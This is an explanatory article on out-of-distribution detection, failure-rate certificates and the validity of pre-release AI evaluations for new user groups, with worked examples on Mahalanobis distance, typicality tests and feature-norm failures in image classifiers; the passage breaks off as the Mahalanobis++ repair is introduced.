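# Out-of-distribution detection and the validity of pre-release evaluations for new user populations

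## Unfamiliar inputs, untested users and what each test measures

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. Pre-release evaluation means testing a model before users receive it. Both address the problem that a developer can test a model only on some inputs from some people, while other people will later use it.

Suppose a company tests its chat assistant with English-speaking adults in the United States, finds the answers acceptable, and then releases it in Brazil, where people write to it in Portuguese. The Brazilians are a new user group, meaning people who share a trait, such as language, country, age or habits of use, that may change what they type or how the model behaves. The difference between the messages in the test and those after release is a distribution shift. In statistics, a distribution is a source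 of data together with how often it produces each kind of item.

Whether the Portuguese messages count as unfamiliar depends on what we compare them with. The assistant is a language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict text from an enormous collection (pretraining) and then train on a much smaller set of example conversations (fine-tuning, or post-training). The pretraining text almost certainly contained a good deal of Portuguese. The fine-tuning conversations may have contained little, and the company's tests contained none. A message is in-distribution relative to a reference set if it comes from the same source as that set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes its test conversations as OOD for the post-training data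 of its safety monitors, though not for the pretraining data, and argues that post-training is where a monitor learns which behaviour is harmful.

Even after the set is named, its boundary remains unclear. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph that someone brightens step by step. No particular step obviously takes it out of the distribution, and strictly speaking only the training examples are indisputably inside it.

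A detector replaces this judgement with a number. The network turns each message into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the message at a given layer. The developer collects the feature vectors of a reference set, then scores each new message by how unusual its vector is. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the reference mean, relative to the spread of the data in each direction. A larger distance means a more unusual message. The developer also picks a threshold, and the detector flags any message that scores above it, perhaps for human review. Some papers put a minus sign in front of the distance, as *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) does, so that familiar images get higher scores.

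### Three questions

The company in the example would like to know several things about its Brazilian release, and they are easy to run together:

- Is this input unlike the reference data?
- Will the model fail on this input?
- How often does the model fail across this user group?

An out-of-distribution detector gives evidence about whether an input is unfamiliar. To look for failures, developers often use a guard model, a classifier that reads conversations and judges whether they are safe. Feng and colleagues describe the difference as one between "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?". A group's failure rate is calculated across many conversations, so measuring it requires a sample of that group's conversations and some way to judge the answers.

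The usual reason for hoping that unfamiliarity can predict failure is that neural networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse on other data. This generally holds, but a model can also handle unfamiliar inputs well or fail on familiar ones. The table gives an example of each, with the company's English test conversations as the reference set.

| | Handled well | Handled badly |
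|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An American asks for a polite email declining an invitation and gets one. | An American asks for the total interest on a loan, a common kind of question in the tests, and gets a wrong figure. |
| **Unfamiliar** | A Brazilian asks for the same email in Portuguese and gets a good one, thanks to the Portuguese in the pretraining text. | A Brazilian describes a symptom in regional slang; the assistant takes the word in its standard sense and offers reassurance when the user needs a doctor. |

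A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag everything in the bottom row and nothing in the top one, so it would hold back the Portuguese email and let the wrong loan figure through. Guérin and colleagues distinguish these two mistakes by their effects. Rejecting good answers makes a system less available, while accepting bad ones makes it less safe. They propose judging a monitor by whether it catches the errors of the particular model it watches, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. The target then depends on the model, so retraining the assistant changes which inputs the monitor should flag, even though the Portuguese messages are as unlike the English ones as before.

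Unfamiliar inputs guarantee failure when the correct answer is not among a model's possible outputs. A classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog" cannot be right about a frog, so the "unfamiliar but handled well" cell is empty in this case. An assistant that writes free text can still answer correctly from general knowledge or say that it does not know.

Engineers of safety-critical systems separately check whether a system is being used under the conditions it was designed for. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of input: those outside these conditions, those unlike the training data, and those on which the model makes errors. If the company had declared its assistant to be for English only, a simple language check would catch the Brazilian messages without feature vectors.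 The declaration still wouldn't show how well the assistant handles those messages.

### What can change when the users change

Let *x* be an input and *y* the right response to it. The probability of the pair is *p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)*, and either factor can change. The first, *p(x)*, is how often people send the input, and the second, *p(y | x)*, describes what counts as a good response to it.

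When only the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, the shift is called covariate shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and has to work at night. The images are darker, but what counts as a pedestrian has not changed. A request for a cover letter written in Portuguese instead of English is roughly the same kind of shift.

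The mix of inputs can shift even when each input is familiar. Suppose an assistant fails on 5% of questions about medicines and 0.5% of all other questions. If 2% of the test questions were about medicines, its overall failure rate in the test was 0.59%. In a new group where 20% of the questions are about medicines, the rate more than doubles to 1.4%, although the testers had seen every type of question. A detector that scores messages one at a time would miss this shift, because only the proportions have changed, and those are visible only across the group's messages as a whole.

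When an input belongs to a new category, none of the responses the model learned is right for it. Most research on OOD detection in images concerns this case, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, describes two test sets for classifiers trained on that collection. One tests covariate shift with documents that belong to the known categories but come from another source, so a classifier should still label a letter as a letter. The other contains documents outside all of those categories, which the classifier should decline to label. New categories that closely resemble known ones are called near-OOD and are harder to notice.

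In the remaining case, called concept shift, *p(x)* stays the same but *p(y | x)* changes, so people send the same inputs but a good answer is different. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a newspaper article that is local news in one city and world news in another. Similarly, if a user asks an assistant in English what number to call for an ambulance, "911" is right in the United States but wrong in Britain, where the number is 999. *SafeWorld* (2024) extends the point to what local law and custom make acceptable. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) applies it to individuals, defining the safety of advice by what happens when a person with particular circumstances and vulnerabilities acts on it. Advice on skipping meals that is harmless for a healthy adult may be dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

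In all these cases the standard depends on something that the message leaves out. Call it *z*: the user's country, say, or state of health. Then

*p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z | x)*, summing over the values of *z*.

The rule for answering a question *x* from a person in a known situation *z*, *p(y | x, z)*, can stay fixed while the mix of situations behind the same words changes. A detector that reads only *x* cannot pick up this change, however good its features are. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), which deals with data arriving over time, calls such a change impossible to detect without labels, meaning correct answers that somebody supplies. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise says that a change can be detected without labels only if it also alters the inputs. The company can have people who know the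 user's situation judge the answers, or it can include *z* in the input. For example, if the app passes the user's country along with the question, a detector can pick up a change in the mix of countries.

Real releases combine all of these differences. The Brazilian users write in another language, ask about a tax system that never came up in testing, and live under different laws.

### Counting errors

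The standard measures are simple, but their names cause trouble. Suppose the company fits a detector to English conversations and tries it on 1,000 fresh English ones, all harmless, and 200 Portuguese ones, of which 10 are harmful. It sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the English conversations. These invented counts follow:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
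| Portuguese, harmless | 133 | 57 | 190 |
| Portuguese, harmful | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The detector flags 50 of the 1,000 in-distribution conversations, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The missed-OOD rate, the share of OOD inputs that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution ones, is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The detector's recall, the share of target cases it catches, is therefore 70% for OOD conversations. Its recall for harmful conversations is also 70% (7 out of 10), but this doesn't show that it recognises harm, because it flags harmless Portuguese conversations just as often (133 out of 190). It is reacting to the language. Those 133 flags are correct as OOD detections, but they are false alarms for the people whose ordinary messages were held up.

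AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. Pairing every Portuguese conversation with every English one makes 200,000 pairs, and AUROC is the share of them in which the Portuguese conversation has the more unusual score, with ties counting half. If the count is 184,000, the AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but a company has to run its detector at some threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) objects that benchmarks often let the threshold vary from one OOD dataset to the next, which nobody can do in live use.

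None of these figures depends on how common OOD inputs are, but a reviewer's workload does. With the same 70% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate, if one conversation in a hundred is Portuguese, then 10,000 conversations produce 70 correct flags and 495 false alarms on English ones. About seven flags in eight are mistakes.

Papers on image classification and papers on safety monitors use "false positive" for opposite errors. Image papers commonly treat in-distribution as the positive class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines its false positive rate as the chance that the detector takes an OOD image for an in-distribution one, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows the same convention. Under that convention, the false positives in the table are the 60 Portuguese conversations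 that the detector missed, and the rate, usually written FPR95, is 30%. Papers on safety monitors treat "flagged as unsafe" as positive. Feng and colleagues set their threshold by the share of safe, in-distribution conversations that exceed it, so their false positives correspond to the 50 English conversations, and the rate is 5%. A low rate means few missed OOD inputs under the first convention and few false alarms under the second.

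Readers also can't infer from a paper's subject alone which class it treats as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, defines OOD images as the positive class, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers never state their choice.

### Estimates and certificates

A group's failure rate requires a different kind of measurement. Suppose the company draws 1,000 conversations at random from its English-speaking adults, and reviewers find no failures. The estimated failure rate is zero, but the assistant may still fail occasionally, since one that fails once in 2,000 conversations would pass this test more often than not.

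A certificate states an upper limit on the failure rate, together with a confidence level, a population and the assumptions behind it. If the true rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the *p* at which that chance is 5%. For *n* = 1,000 it is about 0.3%, and any higher rate would have produced no failures less than one time in twenty. The company can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 0.3%. When there are *k* failures, the limit is the *p* at which the chance of *k* or fewer failures is 5%. Three failures in 1,000 give an estimate of 0.3% and an upper limit of just under 0.8%. Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper.

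The 95% describes the procedure, which over many repetitions yields a limit below the true rate at most 5% of the time. This guarantee no longer holds if 50 of the conversations come from one user, because they are not independent and the sample is in effect smaller than it looks. It also fails if the company tests 20 versions of the assistant and releases the one with the best result, since that result may be partly luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses the second problem by dividing the permitted error among the candidates. With 20 versions, each gets 0.25% instead of 5%, and the limit after a test of 1,000 conversations with no failures rises from 0.3% to 0.6%.

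The population matters at least as much as the arithmetic, and it can be narrower than a reader expects. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability that a model produces harmful output on a given prompt. The population there is the random answers the model might give to that prompt, not users. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a related distinction in a 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation. According to a summary by the trade outlet Executive Gov, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, which can be known exactly, while "generalized accuracy" is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions and can still be quite uncertain.

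Social scientists discuss the wider version of this problem as external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) divides it into the people, tasks and settings to which a finding should extend, and lists participants' unusually high AI literacy as one reason a result may not transfer. The company's certificate covers English-speaking American adults using one version of the assistant. Its Brazilian users had no chance of entering the sample, so the 0.3% limit does not apply to them. Extending it to them would require a further assumption, such as overlap, which means that every kind of input that occurs in use had some chance of occurring in the test.

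## How the Mahalanobis detector works and why it passes points near the mean

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for image classifiers that most later work on Mahalanobis distance builds on. The detector works with a trained classifier without retraining it. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the distance in 1936, after work on comparing skulls by their measurements.

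The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Run every training image through the classifier and record its feature vector, *f(x)*, at the last layer before the output.
2. Average the feature vectors of each class *k* (cats, trucks and so on) to get a class mean, *μₖ*.
3. Estimate one covariance matrix, *S*, for all classes together. This is a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. To get it, subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, then average over all *N* training images: *S = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − μₖ)(f(xᵢ) − μₖ)ᵀ*.
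4. For a new image, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest: *D²(x) = minₖ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)*.
5. Flag the image if *D²* exceeds a threshold, usually the value that lets 95% of in-distribution images pass.

The subtraction in step 3 keeps the distances between classes out of the shared covariance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that the shared covariance is a weighted average of the classes' own covariances, which differs from the covariance of the whole dataset. If cats and trucks lie far apart, the whole-dataset covariance counts the gap between them as ordinary spread, so a strange image in the gap looks less strange.

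Lee and colleagues justify the method with algebra. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all classes share a covariance, the probability of each class given the features has the same form as a standard classifier's output. They infer that a trained classifier's features "might also follow" such Gaussians. The algebra doesn't prove this, because features with other distributions can produce the same form of output.

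Their main results also depend on two additions to the basic distance. The first alters each image slightly to lower its distance, which separated familiar from unfamiliar images better in their experiments. The second combines distances from several layers, with weights learned on validation samples. They tested a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, on house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN). The missed-OOD rate was 45% with the basic distance and under 4% with both additions. It was 68% with a simpler score, the classifier's confidence in its answer.

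### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a company describes each message by two features, its number of words and its number of characters. It expresses both as standard deviations above or below the average. Long messages have more of both, so the features are strongly correlated, say at 0.9. For a message with values *a* and *b*, the formula becomes

*D² = (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19*.

Suppose a long message is at (2, 2) and an odd one, with more words than average but fewer characters, is at (1, −1). The long message is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance, at 2.8 against 1.4. But its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 4.2, compared with 20 for the odd message, because many messages are long and few consist of many very short words. With two Gaussian features, a threshold of about 6 passes 95% of messages, so the detector accepts the long message and flags the odd one.

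Another way to write the squared distance shows where the difference comes from. Any set of correlated features has principal directions, along which the data vary independently of each other in the sense that their correlation is zero. If *yᵢ* is how far a point lies from the mean along direction *i*, and *λᵢ* is the variance of the data in that direction, then

*D² = Σ yᵢ² / λᵢ*.

In the example, the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where words and characters rise together, and 0.1 perpendicular to it. The long message scores 8/1.9, or about 4.2, and the odd message scores 2/0.1, or 20. A small step in a direction where the reference data hardly vary therefore raises the score a lot.

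Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that these low-variance directions contribute most to detection in a real classifier. The classifier had 512 features and was again trained on CIFAR-10. The nine directions with the most variance were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But the other 503 were better at detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.94, as good as all 512 together, compared with 0.88 for the top nine. The AUROC was also 0.94 when Kamoi and Kobayashi ignored the classes and measured distance from a single overall mean.

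That last result makes the method easier to apply to conversations, which don't have class labels. It also justifies examining the simplest case, which uses one mean and one covariance.

### One Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions

Suppose the features of the reference messages follow a single Gaussian distribution in 1,024 dimensions, and the company knows its mean and covariance exactly. One image classifier that Müller and Hein examine has feature vectors of this size. If the company subtracts the mean from a message's features and divides the result along each principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction, it gets 1,024 independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. *D²* is the sum of their squares.

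Each square averages 1 and has a variance of 2, so the sum averages 1,024, with a variance of 2,048 and a standard deviation of about 45. The sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 1,024 degrees of freedom. Its 95th percentile is 1,099.6, so a threshold of about 1,100 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% on reference messages.

A message exactly at the mean scores 0, the lowest possible value, so no threshold of this kind will flag it. Yet reference messages are almost never that close to the mean. Their distances from it cluster around 32, the square root of 1,024, and 95% lie between 30.6 and 33.4. Fewer than one in ten million would have a score, which is the squared distance, below 800.

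In 1,024 dimensions, almost all of a Gaussian's probability lies in a thin shell far from the mean, even though its density is highest at the mean. Density is probability per unit of volume, and here it is about 10²²² times higher at the mean than at a typical message. But there is hardly any volume near the mean, because halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸. The detector ranks inputs by density, as Lee and colleagues note of their own score, so it scores the mean as the most in-distribution point even though almost no messages fall near it.

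The detector can miss a whole user group for this reason. Suppose a group's messages vary less than the reference messages, so that every deviation from the mean is 0.9 of its usual size. Their squared distances would be 0.81 of the usual value and average about 829, with a standard deviation of 37. The threshold is more than seven standard deviations above that average, so the detector would pass practically every message, even though the group's squared distances barely overlap with those of the reference messages.

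The detector also has trouble detecting a group that differs strongly but in only one way. If every member is shifted by five standard deviations along one principal direction and the other 1,023 directions are unchanged, the average score rises by 5² = 25, from 1,024 to 1,049, and the standard deviation rises slightly, to 46. The threshold is then 1.09 standard deviations above the group's average, so the detector flags about 14% of members.

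In two dimensions, the detector would flag the same shift more than 99% of the time. The extra 25 is large compared with the two-dimensional threshold of 6, but small compared with the random variation in a sum of 1,024 squared terms. If the company knew which direction to watch, a test on that direction alone would catch over 99.9% of the group at the same false-alarm rate, but it can't pick the direction in advance when it doesn't know what will change.

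The example is deliberately hard for the detector. A change of language probably moves many features at once, and the squared shifts add up. A shift of five standard deviations in each of ten directions would add 250 to the squared distance, enough for the detector to flag nearly every message.

### Testing ten people together

The company can detect the shifted group much more reliably by pooling messages from its members. It can take one message from each of ten people, average the ten feature vectors, and compute the squared distance of that average from the reference mean. Averaging ten independent messages divides the variance in every direction by ten, so the company multiplies the squared distance by ten to compensate. For ten reference messages, the result has the same distribution as a single message's score, so the threshold can stay at 1,100.

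Averaging doesn't shrink the shift, because all ten people share it, so multiplying by ten raises its contribution from 25 to 250. The pooled score averages 1,274, with a standard deviation of 55, and exceeds 1,100 more than 99.9% of the time. This is a simple version of a test for group means that the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1931.

Averaging the feature vectors works better than averaging the scores, because a score does not record the direction of a deviation. If the company scores each of the ten messages first and then averages the scores, random deviations in different directions cannot cancel out. At the same false-alarm rate, this version detects the shift only about 54% of the time.

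The result depends on several assumptions besides the Gaussian one:

- **All ten people belong to the new group.** If only one does and the others are reference users, the average moves by half a standard deviation and the test raises a flag less than 6% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. The company therefore needs some way of sorting messages by group, such as the user's country.
- **The messages are independent.** Ten messages from one person about one subject share that person's peculiarities. The test could flag an ordinary user from the reference group.
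- **The mean and covariance are accurate.** A 1,024-dimensional covariance matrix has 524,800 separate entries to estimate. With 1,024 reference messages or fewer, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and the formula fails unless the company adds a correction.

The pooled test also fails to flag the group with the shrunken features. The group's mean hasn't moved, so the pooled score again averages 829 and passes.

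### Flagging scores that are too low

The obvious fix is to add a second threshold that flags points in the empty region around the mean. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a general version of this. The paper used generative models, which learn the distribution of whole images and can assign a density to any new one. Earlier experiments had shown that a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns a higher density to images of house numbers than to its own training photographs, even though it never generates anything like a house number.

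Their explanation rests on the typical set, an idea from information theory. The surprise of an input is −log *p(x)*, so a low density means a high surprise. The average surprise over the whole distribution is its entropy, *H*. An input is typical if its surprise is close to that average:

*| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε*,

where *ε* sets how much deviation to allow. An input can fail by being too surprising or not surprising enough. For a Gaussian, surprise is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the rule accepts messages whose *D²* is close to 1,024 and rejects both extremes.

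Suppose the company in the 1,024-dimensional example flags the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of reference scores. The thresholds are then about 937 and 1,115. The table compares the tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | One message, flag above 1,100 | One message, flag below 937 or above 1,115 | Mean of ten, flag above 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference group** | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Spread shrunk to 0.9** | almost 0% | 99.8% | almost 0% |
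| **Shifted by 5 in one direction** | 14% | 9% | over 99.9% |

The second threshold detects the shrunken group and would always flag a message at the exact mean. But it uses half of the permitted false alarms, so the upper threshold has to rise, and detection of the shifted group falls from 14% to 9%.

Nalisnick and colleagues usually apply their test to batches, comparing the average surprise of several images with the entropy. They estimate the entropy from the training images and set *ε* by resampling held-out images. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while falsely flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. But it averages scores rather than feature vectors, so it would have the same weakness on the shifted group described above.

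The test also did poorly on near-OOD images. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset, even with 150 images in each batch. A model trained on celebrity portraits gave CIFAR images almost the same range of densities as portraits. As a set, the CIFAR images were closer to the expected surprise than held-out portraits were, so no choice of *ε* could separate them reliably.

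Results on single images are mixed too. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) compared one-sided and two-sided tests on several models, including a plain Gaussian fitted to the pixels of CIFAR-10. Ranking images by density under that Gaussian is equivalent to ranking them by Mahalanobis distance from the average image. For house numbers, the one-sided AUROC was 0.02, meaning that almost every house number was closer to the average image than almost every CIFAR-10 photograph was. The two-sided test raised the AUROC to 0.76 for house numbers but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.69 for celebrity portraits. So the failure doesn't require a complicated neural network, and flagging unusually small distances as well as large ones only partly fixes it.

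### Objections to typicality

The Gaussian example works because its 1,024 independent terms average out, which keeps nearly all scores close to 1,024. Real data may not do this. Wang and colleagues write that it is hard to extend the typical set beyond simple cases, such as distributions with independent components, while keeping scores this concentrated. If normal inputs range from very low to very high surprise, an input far from the average surprise is not unusual.

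Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, show that some CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds get very high densities. The typicality test ranked these photographs among the most unusual images, ahead of the house numbers it was supposed to find. Its AUROC for house numbers was still 0.79, compared with 0.11 for density alone, but for celebrity portraits it was 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

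One way to avoid the problem is to convert the data into a distribution whose typical set is known. A normalising flow is a generative model that turns images into Gaussian noise and back, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) uses the shell of that Gaussian as the typical set. An accurate conversion is necessary but difficult. When Nalisnick and colleagues tried a test based on distance from the shell, it flagged only 35% of batches of 25 house-number images, while their own test flagged all of them.

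Even with a perfect conversion, some atypical inputs still lie on the shell. Wang and colleagues construct an example that repeats two numbers whose squares average exactly 1. A vector of 1,024 such numbers has a squared distance of exactly 1,024, so its score is perfectly typical, although independent draws would never produce such a pattern. To detect such inputs, a test has to check the pattern of the numbers as well as their total size.

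Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a more basic objection. Even if a model gives the true density of the data exactly, that density depends on how the data are represented. For example, if a quantity *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere. If we record *z = x²* instead, the objects are the same and anyone can recover *x* from *z*. But small values are now squeezed together, so an object with *x* = 0.1 has nine times the density of one with *x* = 0.9.

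Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable reversible change of representation can give the points of a distribution almost any densities. Another can make the density equal everywhere, so every point has exactly the average surprise and the typicality test accepts them all. A change of representation can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. They conclude that calling something an anomaly because of its density involves an assumption about the representation, and that users of these methods rarely state it.

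Mahalanobis distances stay the same when the features are rescaled or mixed linearly, because the covariance changes to match. Nonlinear changes such as squaring do alter them, and the layers of a neural network apply many such changes. The distances therefore depend on which layer the features come from, and Lee and colleagues found that detection quality varied from layer to layer. The layers may also discard information. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no distance computed from the features can reveal a difference the features don't capture.

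One possible answer to the objection about representation is for the detector to divide an input's density under the reference distribution by its density under a background distribution that represents anomalies. A reversible change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But this method requires specifying what anomalies look like. Le Lan and Dinh cite a concurrent proof that this requirement can't be avoided in general, because no test is guaranteed to do better than chance against a completely unspecified alternative.

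### What later work has made of typicality

Researchers disagree about why density fails. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in a 2021 paper that the cause is errors in the models' estimates, and they rejected the typical set as the explanation, according to Bomatter and colleagues. The two accounts may fit different cases. The calculation above has no estimation error, so the empty centre is real for a high-dimensional Gaussian, but that doesn't show that image models assign high density to house numbers for the same reason.

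Some of the newer methods look for patterns within a single input. Wang and colleagues check whether the residuals left after a model's predictions are still correlated with one another. With the plain Gaussian model, this raised the AUROC for house numbers to 0.95, but the AUROC for portraits was slightly below that of the two-sided test. Bomatter and colleagues use a flow to turn an image into noise, then test whether the individual values look like independent draws from a Gaussian. Their AUROC was 0.95 for house numbers and 0.67 for portraits. They report that their flow handles large plain backgrounds badly, so the method sometimes flags ordinary photographs that contain them.

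Other papers keep the idea of typicality but measure it differently. *LACToS* (2026) adapts it to find anomalies in parts of an image. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Such a model estimates how steeply the log-density changes around an input and how sharply it curves, and the score is the squared steepness divided by the curvature. For a standard Gaussian, this equals the squared distance from the mean divided by the number of dimensions, so it is close to 1 on the shell and 0 at the mean. The normal value varies for other data, so *SCOPED* learns it from in-distribution examples instead of assuming it is 1.

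The same researchers later compared a typicality score of this kind with the plain one-Gaussian Mahalanobis distance, using features from existing vision and language models (*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026). On two difficult sets of near-OOD images, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.71 with the smallest version of a vision model, against 0.61 for typicality. With the largest version, both reached about 0.88. In their comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, the larger models placed the OOD images further from the mean, where a single upper threshold can catch them. The empty centre did little harm on these benchmarks, but that depends on where the model places the inputs, and a company can't assume the same for users whose messages it has never collected.

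## Plain-coloured images that image classifiers fail to flag

Mahalanobis detectors often accept completely black images, which should be easy to reject because they look nothing like a photograph of a cat or a truck. In 2023 Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein assembled 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as noise and single colours, as a basic test for detectors fitted to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. A detector fails a set if it accepts at least 10% of the images when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs. Müller and Hein ran these tests on a range of trained classifiers, and the Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of the 17 with one classifier and 14 with another.

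Their explanation starts with the length, or norm, of the feature vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared features. An image with little variation in colour often produces small activations in the network and so a short vector. Müller and Hein plotted length against distance score for four classifiers. In three of them, short vectors got low scores whether or not the images belonged to ImageNet's categories.

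### The origin, the overall mean and the class means

A short vector lies near the origin, the point where every feature is 0, but it may not be near a mean. Suppose a classifier has two classes with means at (10, 0) and (0, 10). The overall mean is (5, 5), about 7 units from the origin, and each class mean is 10 units from the origin.

Müller and Hein measured the vector's length, which is its distance from the origin, and used its distance from the nearest class mean as the score. This score doesn't use the overall mean, so their result differs from the earlier 1,024-dimensional calculation, in which a point scores 0 because it is exactly at the mean.

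An example with one class shows how a point near the origin can go unflagged. Suppose the reference photographs have two features, and their feature vectors have an average length of 10 with a standard deviation of 5. The vectors point roughly along the first axis, and their angles have a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). The first feature then has a mean of about 10 and a standard deviation of about 5, and the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.1.

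Now a plain grey square produces the vector (0.3, 0.4). It points 53 degrees away from the axis, about nine standard deviations from the usual direction. But its squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean is only

*(9.7 / 5)² + (0.4 / 1.1)² ≈ 3.9*,

which is below the threshold of about 6 for two Gaussian features. The reference lengths vary so much that a length near zero is not very unusual. And because the vector is so short, even a large difference in direction moves it only a small distance.

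Müller and Hein directly tested the effect of feature-vector length on SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 1,024 features. They took OOD photographs from NINCO, a test set checked by hand to exclude anything in ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They multiplied the feature vectors of these photographs by a factor *α* and left the ImageNet vectors unchanged. The detector caught every OOD image when they doubled the lengths and accepted every one when they halved them. It still accepted every one as they reduced *α* to 0, where all the photographs had the same vector of zeros.

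At *α* = 0, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin to the nearest class mean, *minₖ μₖᵀ S⁻¹ μₖ*, so at least one of the 1,000 class means must lie within the threshold of the origin. The threshold is large because the training images' squared distances from their own class means average 1,024, as calculated earlier. The zero vector can therefore be unlike every training image and still pass.

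Short vectors explain missed plain-coloured images better than they explain missed unfamiliar photographs. Earlier work had treated short vectors as a sign of unfamiliarity, but Müller and Hein found that NINCO photographs often have longer vectors than ImageNet ones. With SwinV2-B, however, a large share of the NINCO photographs had fairly short vectors, and the detector systematically accepted them.

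### How the features depart from the Gaussian model

SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, but its Mahalanobis detector has a missed-OOD rate of 58.2% on NINCO. A vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, is less accurate at 84.5% but has a much lower missed-OOD rate of 31.3%. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more categories, so NINCO may not be OOD relative to their pretraining data, although it is OOD relative to the 1,000-category set used to fit the detector.

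Müller and Hein checked whether each network's features fit the detector's assumption of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance *S*. If they did, the squared lengths of the vectors in class *k* would cluster around *tr(S) + ‖μₖ‖²*, the total variance plus the squared length of the class mean. Artificial vectors drawn from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features hardly varied in length within a class. The real vectors varied far more, both within classes and between them, and some were extremely long. Large deviations from the class means were also much more common than in a Gaussian distribution. The ViT's features were close to Gaussian in both respects.

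Some classes also varied more than others. Müller and Hein measured this by squaring the relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, then averaging over classes and directions. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT, which correspond to typical differences of about 51% and 22%.

As a result, false alarms are spread unevenly across classes. The SwinV2-B detector wrongly flags 5% of ImageNet test images by design, but these images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. If the detector flagged 5% of the roughly 50,000 test images at random, they would come from about 900 classes. Classes whose images vary more than the shared covariance allows for get more than their share of false alarms, which the overall 5% rate doesn't show.

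### Dividing each vector by its length

The repair, which Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++, is to divide every feature vector by its own length:

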